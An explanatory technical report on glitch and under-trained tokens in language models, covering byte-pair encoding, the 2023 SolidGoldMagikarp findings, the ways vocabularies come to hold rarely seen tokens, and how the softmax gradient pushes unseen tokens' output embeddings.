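# Rare and under-trained tokens: their geometry in language models and the failures they cause

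## Tokens, embeddings and the first glitch tokens

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works on tokens, which are units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes, each with a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. Vocabularies run from about 32,000 tokens to more than 260,000. The model represents each token with vectors, lists of numbers that it uses in all later computation. It learns what a token means only from training text in which the token occurs, and some tokens hardly ever occur. When one of these appears in the input, the model may treat it as a different word, fail to repeat it or produce garbage. Researchers call tokens with this effect glitch tokens. They became widely known in February 2023 through GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still lists GPT-6 and Claude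 Opus 5 among the models with the problem.

### One sentence through a model

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and from different data. The tokenizer for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits the sentence "There has been an appetite." into "There", " has", " been", " an", " appetite" and ".". These tokens have the numbers 1858, 468, 587, 281, 20788 and 13, according to the token lists in Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). The spaces are part of the tokens, so " There" with a space in front is a separate token, number 1318. Nothing in the vocabulary links it to 1858, so the model has to learn that the two are the same word.

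Next the model replaces each number with a vector by looking it up in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token. Row 20788, for example, is the input embedding of " appetite". In the smallest GPT-2, the matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. A row contains information about its token's spelling only if training has put it there. A person can read an unfamiliar word letter by letter, but a model can't do the same for a token with an uninformative vector, because it doesn't receive the letters.

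The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In nearly all current models, these are the layers of a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from that position and the ones before it. A hidden state is the vector the model has computed at a position. The final hidden state at " an", written $h$, carries information from "There has been an", and the model uses it to predict the fifth token.

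For the prediction it needs an output embedding for each token, again one vector per vocabulary entry. The dot product of $h$ with the output embedding $u_i$ of token $i$ gives a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$z_i = h \cdot u_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so every token's logit affects every prediction, even if the token never occurs in the text.

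Training adjusts the vectors and the layers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that when a token never appears in the training text, training still updates its output embedding at every step, but its input embedding, if that is a separate vector, changes only through weight decay (a small shrinkage of the parameters towards zero at each step). Without weight decay on the input embedding matrix, the vector keeps its initial value.

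Many models use the same matrix for input and output, so each token has one vector for both. These models have tied embeddings, while models with two separate matrices have untied embeddings. Tying saves parameters, and the saving is substantial in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the untied Pythia 70M, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, but GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, has untied ones. Among later models, Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

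When a model shares one matrix between its input and output embeddings, that matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) matrix and one with separate (untied) matrices. They fitted a linear map between the matrices and then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tied matrix averaged 0.719 against the untied run's output embeddings and 0.525 against its input embeddings. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying was not the only difference between them, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering. This suggests that when a tied model reads a rare token, the vector it looks up has been shaped largely by the token's role in prediction.

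### Byte-pair encoding and the long tail

Most models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters, counts all neighbouring pairs in a collection of documents, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (University of Washington lecture *Tokenization*, 2026). GPT-2 and many later models start from bytes instead, which makes little difference for this report.

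Suppose the documents contain "cat" six times, "cats" three times and "hat" four times, and nothing else.

| Step | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+t 13, c+a 9, h+a 4, t+s 3 | "at" |
| 2 | c+at 9, h+at 4, at+s 3 | "cat" |
| 3 | h+at 4, cat+s 3 | "hat" |
| 4 | cat+s 3 | "cats" |

The vocabulary now holds five letters and four merged tokens. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "chat" starts as c, h, a, t. The first rule makes it c, h, at; the second does not apply, because "c" is not next to "at"; and the third makes it c, hat. The model would therefore receive two tokens, "c" and "hat". Although "at" was the most frequent pair, after four merges none of the original words produces it, because every occurrence is merged into a longer token. BPE still keeps "at" in the vocabulary, and such leftovers are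 one of several sources of tokens that a model rarely receives.

Token counts would be uneven even without leftover tokens, because token frequencies are heavy-tailed. A few tokens make up most of any text, and a very long list of others share the rest. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words cover roughly 75% of the tokens in common benchmarks. When Kim enlarged a model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries with data and computation held fixed, the imbalance grew. Nearly all the improvement in predictions came from the frequent words, while predictions of rare words got worse. Land and Bartolo's plot of token counts in the training data of the open model OLMo v1.7 spans ten orders of magnitude.

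### February 2023

By early 2023, a few GPT-3 users already knew that the model had trouble with the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". In a Twitter thread of 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one poster named it as a favourite and suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat it as a "fun exercise". Three days later, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that many other strings caused similar trouble.

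Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found glitch tokens by accident while developing a method of prompt generation. The method searches for the input that makes a chosen output most probable. An optimizer cannot adjust discrete tokens gradually, so it searches over their continuous embeddings instead, staying close to the vectors of real tokens. This relies on related tokens having nearby embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had seen that they do by grouping the GPT embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around a chosen number of centres. Many of the groups made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centre, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and assorted control characters. These tokens rarely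 belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest to. The explanation that held up for GPT-2 small and GPT-J, though not for GPT-2 XL, was that many of them lay unusually close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings.

A web search for the strings turned up nothing substantial, so the two researchers tried them in ChatGPT. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT returned "distribute". Over many attempts, it consistently returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and " reception" for " guiActiveUn". It stalled on most of the other strings.

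ChatGPT offered no control over its settings and changed from day to day, so Rumbelow and Watkins ran their main tests on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They wrote twelve variants of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?" and ran them at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. The same prompt should then always give the same completion, but it often did not. Some completions were evasions ("I can't hear you"), and some substituted an unrelated word or another of the anomalous strings. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model replied "You're a jerk." Other completions spelled out, letter by letter, words that had no connection with the request. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the many thousands of completions involved " newcom", an ordinary token that the models could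 repeat without trouble.

To count these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins used a prompt asking for each of the 50,257 tokens to be repeated. Pattern matching on the completions ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the remaining tokens in lists of fifty, which narrowed the set to 374. They sorted these by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The merely confused tokens are mostly word endings. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", but could readily produce the bare fragments in other circumstances. The boundary between the groups is a judgment call, and Rumbelow and Watkins describe their working definition as "somewhat fuzzy".

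Watkins told Vice, in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, that a small change to a string, such as one different letter, was enough for the model to repeat it correctly. Vice's reporters also found that ChatGPT copied "TheNitroFan" without difficulty. These results suggest that the models are not simply bad at copying odd strings. A changed string no longer matches the single vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer breaks it into other, more familiar tokens. The follow-up post has a more systematic control. GPT-2 and GPT-J have no instruction tuning and mostly ignore a request to repeat something, so Rumbelow and Watkins showed them three examples of a string followed by its copy before giving them the test string.

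| Model | Embeddings | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | tied | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | tied | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | untied | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every random string of letters and digits in the nonsense column but failed on four in five of the anomalous tokens. A reader of the post suggested that untied embeddings make copying harder for GPT-J, since what it learns about a token as input does not carry over to producing that token as output. This may well contribute, but GPT-2 small has tied embeddings and did no better.

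Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the tokenizer had been built from raw scraped web text, full of Reddit usernames, game logs and the back ends of shopping sites, while the models were trained on more carefully chosen text. The tokens would then have played very little part in training, and the model "doesn't know what to do" with them. They guessed that the answers varied at temperature 0 because of rounding errors, which can change which token is chosen when the top logits are almost equal. They called all this a possible and partial explanation, and could not explain why such tokens would gather near the centroid. They also could not check it without access to OpenAI's training data. Rumbelow told Vice that it did not fully account for "the extent of the weirdness". OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment. By 14 February ChatGPT repeated the strings normally, while the older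 GPT-3 models still failed.

### Rare, under-trained and glitch

The 2023 explanation links a fact about text to one about training and then to one about behaviour, and the three are easy to confuse.

A token is rare if it makes up a small share of some body of text. Rarity alone need not cause harm. A token that occurs once per billion tokens will appear about 10,000 times in a training run of ten trillion tokens, which may be plenty. In a run of ten billion, it will appear only about ten times, which is probably too few.

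An under-trained token is one that a particular model has seen so seldom that its vectors carry little or no learned meaning. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred in the training data. A token can be under-trained in one model but not in another that uses the same tokenizer. GPT-2, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 all use the GPT-2 tokenizer, so " SolidGoldMagikarp" is in all three vocabularies. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the tokens they most suspected of being under-trained, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" met that standard in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose training data was probably closer to the tokenizer's. A token's strange appearance is not reliable evidence that it is under-trained either. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*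 (2026) traces some ethically troubling clusters of vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B to words that were over-represented in training.

A glitch token is one that makes a model behave abnormally when it appears in the input. Definitions vary, however. Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), in *Glitch Tokens*, define the term by anomalous output, as do Tang and colleagues, whereas Land and Bartolo, in their abstract, apply it to tokens nearly or entirely absent from training. The count depends heavily on the definition. In Llama 3 8B, which has 128,256 tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 as under-trained, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size, Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 glitch tokens when the model only had to repeat each token, 16,579 when it also had to spell it, and 22,026, or 17%, when it also had to count the characters.

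Part of that gap comes from procedure, since Land and Bartolo prompted the model only with the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and set a strict threshold. But part of it must be real. Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are largely specific to particular tokens, because more than 80% of each vocabulary passes. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the failing tokens are under-trained. A token could appear millions of times in ordinary prose without the model ever needing to learn how many letters it has.

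## How a vocabulary comes to hold tokens the model rarely sees

A token in the vocabulary can be rare or absent in the training text for several unrelated reasons. Land and Bartolo found most of these reasons in their survey of open models, often more than one in the same model.

### Tokenizers built on different data

The tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida", " Smartstocks" and " davidjl" (from davidjl123) come from the usernames of people who took part in r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. The names of the most prolific counters appeared often enough in the tokenizer's data for BPE to turn them into single tokens.

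Other strange entries in the GPT-2 vocabulary come from software. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable" and "wcsstore" belong to the code behind an online shop, and they appear together in what looks like the listing for a dress. "ForgeModLoader" comes from Minecraft logs and "srfN" from a saved game of Kerbal Space Program. " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Nobody has found a source for "?????-?????-".

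The 2023 explanation, that such text was largely missing from the models' own training data, can't fully explain the case of GPT-2. One of its tokens is a long run of "ÃÂ", produced by a text-encoding error. It occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and every occurrence is in a page from archive.org.

Comparing models that share a tokenizer but not their training data gives better evidence. For each model, the table gives the number of tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained, out of those they tested.

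| Tokenizer | Model | Model's training data | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | probably close to the tokenizer's | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | different | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | different | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | same as the tokenizer's | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | same as the tokenizer's | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 of 993 |

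The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokenizer and the model on the Pile, a public collection of text. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it had almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Pythia is about as large as OLMo and had only 14. The data may not be the only cause, since OLMo v1.7's training also applied weight decay differently, and Land and Bartolo think this choice can affect how badly rare tokens fare. But the GPT-2 family shows the same pattern, and they conclude that a match between the tokenizer's data and the model's data matters more than anything except vocabulary size.

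Even GPT-NeoX had ten under-trained tokens, including "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav". A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can't explain these. They look like pieces of "AFFIRMED", " taxpayer" and " affidavit".

### Fragments of longer tokens

Real vocabularies contain leftovers like "at" in the earlier BPE example. In the GPT-2 vocabulary, " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are tokens 42089 and 42090. The numbers follow the order of the merges, so as soon as BPE had created " TheNitrome", the most frequent remaining pair was " TheNitrome" plus "Fan". Nearly every " TheNitrome" in the tokenizer's data must therefore have come just before "Fan", so after the second merge the shorter token almost never appeared in that data.

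Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common such fragments are. For each token they computed

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

where $F_1$ is how often the token appears in the encoded text and $F_2$ is how often the longer tokens built from it appear. In the toy vocabulary of "cat", "cats" and "hat", the leftover "at" has $F_1 = 0$ and $F_2 = 13$, so $R = 0$. For "cat" the counts are 6 and 3, and $R$ is about 0.67.

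A low $R$ picks out useful prefixes such as "re" as well as fragments, so Sun and colleagues added a condition on the neighbouring tokens. Many different tokens can follow "re", but only a few endings can follow " includ". They measured this variety as entropy and required it to be low on at least one side of the token. They then encoded about 171 billion tokens of English web text with six tokenizers. Fragments made up 10.4% of the English part of the vocabulary for Gemma 3, 8.1% for Llama 3 and 8.0% for o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues had set stricter cut-offs for these three tokenizers, which use a variant of BPE, but their shares were still higher than those for DeepSeek-V3 (6.5%), Qwen (5.1%) and BLOOM (4.1%).

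Most of these fragments are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's strict sense. $R$ is a proportion, so a fragment of a very common word can have a low $R$ and still occur often. Some fragments also appear in correctly spelled words. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits " democratically" into the fragments " democr" and "atically".

Other tokens appear mostly in misspellings and broken words. One is " practition" in GPT-2's vocabulary, which also contains " practitioner". The shorter token occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, including once in the misspelling "practitionerr". The tokenizer learned the merge that forms "err" before the one that forms " practitioner", so it applies the "err" merge first and splits the word into " practition" and "err".

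Byte-level BPE also leaves tokens that are only part of a character. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, and BPE may merge two of them before it adds the third. The two-byte token then stays in the vocabulary, although it is not a complete character.

### Single documents and repositories

BPE counts how often a pair occurs, but not how many documents it occurs in. If one file repeats a string 10,000 times, that string outranks a word that occurs once in each of 9,000 files. Land and Bartolo traced such tokens to their sources in StarCoder2, a family of code models whose developers published the tokenizer's training data. Several long tokens came from one document that illustrates long Java variable names by repeating the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" without spaces. "BjKPZFq" came from a document full of encoded binary data, and "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a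 list of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect.

The "Lorem ipsum" tokens are useless even to programmers who use the same placeholder. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) point out in *From Where Words Come* that the longest one misspells "ipsum" as "ipum". The vocabulary also holds all the intermediate pieces from which BPE assembled that token, and many of them look under-trained.

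To see how typical this is, Chizhov and colleagues selected the 2% of tokens in each of three code models' vocabularies whose vectors were closest to those of known under-trained tokens. They sorted these tokens by type.

| Type of token | StarCoder2 3B | CodeGemma 7B | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable and function names, or parts of them | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Other words in Latin script | 24.7% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
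| Punctuation | 12.2% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Latin words in capitals | 8.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Words and characters in other scripts | 2.6% | 60.9% | 92.9% |
| Special tokens, numbers and the rest | 7.8% | 17.0% | 0.7% |

StarCoder2 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, and variable names are the largest group among its suspicious tokens. The other two models have much larger vocabularies that cover many human languages, and most of their suspicious tokens come from those languages. But the percentages count all suspicious tokens, many of which turn out to be harmless. In the larger StarCoder2 15B, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 128 of the 968 tokens they tested.

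Chizhov and colleagues also built a tokenizer from 36,052 files and recorded how many code repositories contained each merge. They trained a small model with this tokenizer and found that some of the under-trained tokens came from the first 5,000 merges, which are supposed to be the most useful. "PHPFHIR" occurred in a single PHP project and "chordie" in a collection of guitar tools. A merge can't occur in more repositories than its parts do, so every longer token built on "PHPFHIR" is confined to that project. By contrast, "perty", "verride" and "urrent" occurred in many repositories and still looked under-trained, because they are fragments of "property", "override" and "current". With so few files, one project influences the vocabulary more than it would in a commercial tokenizer, but the StarCoder2 documents show that published models have the problem too.

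### Bytes, reserved tokens and unreachable tokens

Some vocabulary entries never appear in training text, either by design or because of a configuration error. Text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, never contains 13 of the 256 possible bytes. Eleven of them, F5 to FF in hexadecimal, would begin sequences that UTF-8 does not use. The other two, C0 and C1, would begin two-byte codes for characters that already fit in one byte. A tokenizer that includes every byte therefore has at least 13 tokens that the model can't learn from valid text. Some developers include only the other 243 bytes. StarCoder2's tokenizer also omits F1, which would be needed only for characters that Unicode has not yet assigned. If a text contains that byte, the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-document marker.

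Developers also add tokens by hand, such as padding markers and numbered placeholders for later use. Jamba v0.1, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes the tokenizer of the company's open models as o200k plus markers for a chat format, with 201,088 tokens in all. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very small embeddings. These are reserved special tokens and some single bytes, including F5. Some special tokens do get some training. Land and Bartolo often found signs of it in mask tokens, which should never occur in ordinary text. They suspect that the training data included code and guides about language models in which the token's name appears.

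A vocabulary may also contain tokens that its own tokenizer never produces. To find these unreachable tokens, Land and Bartolo convert each token to text, encode the text again and check whether the same token comes back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that developers added by hand fail this test, and all of them are clearly untrained. StableLM2 uses a version of OpenAI's older cl100k tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, so the multi-digit tokens it inherited are never used. Ordinary input can't produce unreachable tokens, so they are wasteful but mostly harmless. Some unreachable tokens have still been trained. OLMo has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them appear in its training data. An incompatible update to the tokenizer software explains part of this discrepancy.

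### Mismatched preprocessing

If the tokenizer's training text is cleaned or converted differently from the model's, the effect is the same as a difference in the data. For example, Windows files end each line with a carriage return and a newline, while most other systems use only a newline. Mistral 7B's vocabulary contains many strings with a carriage return attached, such as "});" with a carriage return, and these are its main source of under-trained tokens. BPE can only have learned these tokens from text with carriage returns, so the model's own training data had most likely lost its carriage returns. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the newline appears untrained, including the tab and the carriage return.

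Yi 9B has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a newline as "\n", so a program that dropped the backslash would turn "\nConsequently" into "nConsequently". Land and Bartolo also suspect a mishandled newline.

The cl100k tokenizer lets a token begin with a punctuation mark, which is why "$PostalCodesNL" includes its dollar sign. A small difference in the preceding characters, even a single space, can make the tokenizer split the string differently, so an already rare token occurs even less often.

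### Chinese spam in o200k

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with the o200k tokenizer, which has more tokens for languages other than English. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, posted a list of the tokenizer's 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling and pornography.

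For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label every token with at least three Chinese characters, more than 1,600 in total. The panel classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 were about gambling, including "天天中彩票" ("everyday lottery"), and 219 were about adult content. The rest advertise video sites and unofficial game servers or are odd phrases, such as one meaning "leave something for the master". GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens by the same definition, and Qwen's had 48.

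The phrases probably came from spam that advertisers plant on unrelated websites so that search engines will index it. MIT Technology Review mentions a search page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site whose name appears in at least five o200k tokens. In mC4, a public collection of web text, Zhang and colleagues found a page from a Chinese news site with ordinary content in the middle and spam at the top and bottom. One gambling token occurred there 67 times.

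The reason GPT-4o handles these tokens badly is less clear. Sander Land told MIT Technology Review that developers usually train the tokenizer early and then keep filtering the model's training data for months. If so, the spam was in the tokenizer's data but was mostly removed before the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were in the data for the model's initial training but not for the later stages. They note that when a prompt contains one polluted token, the model tends to answer with related ones, which suggests it learned something about them. Each explanation may be right for some tokens, since GPT-4o could repeat 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese ones. OpenAI has not released the data that would settle the question. GPT-5 and gpt-oss have the same Chinese tokens.

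### Large and extended vocabularies

BPE adds tokens roughly in order of falling frequency, so the last entries of a large vocabulary are among the rarest. In a multilingual vocabulary, the tokens for a language are trained only on that language's share of the text. Gemma's 256,000 tokens include German words with the long s (ſ), a letter long out of use. *MUTANT* (2025) isolates the effect of the last entries by comparing two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One fills the last 10% with more pieces of words, as BPE normally does, and the other with sequences of several words. The model with the ordinary BPE tokenizer had far more tokens whose vectors lay close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training.

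Vocabulary size alone does not determine how many tokens are under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B, which has the same vocabulary.

Developers who extend an existing vocabulary inherit its under-trained tokens and add new ones. StableLM2 12B, which keeps the cl100k vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, had 138 confirmed under-trained tokens. Llama 3 8B, which adds 28,000 tokens to cl100k, had 556. Qwen1.5 32B, which extends it to more than 150,000, had 2,450. Qwen's additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that never occur in normal text. The three models also differ in their training data, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the added tokens.

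The usual way to extend a vocabulary also creates unreachable tokens. Developers train a second tokenizer on text in the new language and append whatever tokens the first one lacks, but the extended tokenizer still applies the old merges first. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that already splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" doesn't change the split, because the old merges combine the letters before the new ones can apply.

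Purason and colleagues tested this on four tokenizers and 70 languages. On average, about 4% of the added tokens were unreachable through merges when they added 1,000, and 8–11% when they added 32,000. They then encoded 10,000 documents in each language with the extended Qwen2.5 tokenizer, and 20.9% of the new tokens never appeared when 32,000 had been added. When they instead extended the tokenizer by continuing its original sequence of merges on the new text, which leaves no token unreachable, 7.0% never appeared. So about a third of the unused tokens would probably have been too rare to appear in the documents anyway, and the rest went unused because of how the two vocabularies were joined.

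## How the training loss pushes a rare token's output vector

Training keeps changing a rare token's output embedding, regardless of why the token is rare, because every token's logit affects every prediction. The formula for this change explains why rare tokens' embeddings tend to move together.

### The gradient of an output embedding

Suppose the correct next token at some position is $y$. The loss there is $L = -\log p_y$, and substituting the softmax formula gives

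$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token $i$ gives $p_i - 1[i=y]$, where $1[i=y]$ is 1 if $i$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The logit is $z_i = h \cdot u_i$, so its derivative with respect to the output embedding $u_i$ is $h$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - 1[i=y])\,h$$

Where token $i$ is the correct answer, gradient descent adds a multiple of the hidden state to the token's output vector $u_i$, and the multiple is larger when the model gave the token a lower probability $p_i$. Everywhere else, it subtracts a multiple of the hidden state proportional to $p_i$. These updates pull $u_i$ towards the hidden states where the token is the answer and push it away from all the others, so the vector of a token that never occurs is only pushed away.

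The push is how the model learns that a token is unlikely. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that under plain gradient descent a token's logit stops drifting, on average, once its mean predicted probability equals its frequency in the data. A token that never occurs has a frequency of zero, but softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the push never quite ends.

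### Five tokens and two contexts

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, whose output embeddings all start at zero. Every logit is then zero and every probability is 0.2. The training text has two contexts. The first has hidden state $h_1 = (1, 0.2)$ and the answer A, and the second has $h_2 = (1, -0.2)$ and the answer B. With a step size of 1, summing the updates from both contexts gives these moves:

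| Token | From the first context | From the second context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.16) | (−0.2, 0.04) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| B | (−0.2, −0.04) | (0.8, −0.16) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| C, D and E, each | (−0.2, −0.04) | (−0.2, 0.04) | (−0.4, 0) |

The output vectors of the three unseen tokens all move by the same amount, directly opposite the mean hidden state, which is (1, 0). Nothing in the text distinguishes these tokens, so the updates don't separate their vectors. After this step, each token has a probability of about 0.12 in both contexts, and the next step moves its vector by only 0.24, because under plain gradient descent the push weakens as the token's probability falls.

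The five moves also sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this always happens with plain gradient descent on the output layer. The probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the factors $p_i - 1[i=y]$ sum to zero in every context, and the centroid of the output embeddings stays where it started. An older explanation of why embeddings drift away from the origin, the "common enemy effect", is that every vector except the correct token's moves away from the hidden state. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk call this incomplete because the correct token's single large move balances all the small ones. Kar checked the result on a softmax layer with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. After 300 steps, plain gradient descent had moved the centroid by about $5 \times 10^{-17}$, which is rounding error, whereas Adam, the optimizer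 most developers use, had moved it by 0.66.

Unseen tokens do move together in real models. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) trained existing models further on new text, mostly Korean. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B's output matrix, 85,143 were never the answer in that text. A single direction accounted for 66% of the unseen tokens' squared movement in Qwen, 73% in OLMo-2-1B and 81% in Pythia-1.4B. For tokens that were the answer at least 1,000 times, the share was 3% to 13%.

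The direction matched the example less closely. Han and colleagues computed the mean hidden state before the extra training and compared its opposite with the direction the absent tokens had moved. The cosine similarity was 0.40 for Qwen on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B on mathematical text. Random directions would give about 0.03 and 0.02, so the prediction is much better than chance, but both results fell short of the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Part of the gap comes from Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. Correcting for that raised Qwen's figure to 0.50.

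### A best vector infinitely far away

The idea that this push distorts the whole embedding matrix comes from Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that almost every pair of word embeddings had a positive cosine similarity. Their explanation begins with how rare most words are. Even a common word like "is" makes up only about 1% of the words in their data, so the loss pushes its vector away at about 99% of positions, and most words are far rarer.

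To analyse the extreme case, Gao and colleagues considered a word that never appears and held all other parameters fixed. Apart from a constant, the average loss over $M$ positions then depends on the word's vector $u$ as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\left(e^{h_i \cdot u} + C_i\right)$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of the exponentials for all the other words at position $i$. Each term gets smaller as $h_i \cdot u$ falls, but it always stays above $\log C_i$. Now suppose some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving $u$ further along $v$ lowers every term at once, and the loss gets ever closer to its lower bound without reaching it. No finite vector is the best one, because a longer vector in the same direction is always better. In the five-token example, $(-1, 0)$ is such a direction, since its dot product with both hidden states is −1.

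Gao and colleagues prove that a direction $v$ of this kind exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. One half of the proof follows from the dot products: if every hidden state has a negative dot product with $v$, then so does every weighted average of them, so no weighted average can be zero.

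A third context with hidden state $(-1, 0)$ would break the condition in the example. The three hidden states now average to the origin under weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, so any direction that lowers an unseen token's logit in one context raises it in another. If the other four tokens stay at zero, the vector that minimizes the loss for the unseen token is about $(-0.43, 0)$. Moving it further in that direction would increase the loss in the third context by more than it reduces the loss in the first two.

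Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the hidden states of real models. Gao and colleagues argue that the condition almost always holds when a model applies layer normalization just before its output layer. Layer normalization shifts and scales each hidden state so that its coordinates sum to zero. It then multiplies coordinate $k$ by a learned number $g_k$ and adds a learned bias $b_k$. Every resulting hidden state satisfies

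$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}$$

so all of them lie in one flat plane (a hyperplane, in more than three dimensions). The plane misses the origin unless the sum on the right is exactly zero, which training has no reason to produce. This proves that a suitable direction exists, but not that it matters much. If the sum is close to zero, moving along the direction that the proof supplies hardly lowers the token's logit. The proof also doesn't cover models such as Llama, which use a simpler normalization that neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias.

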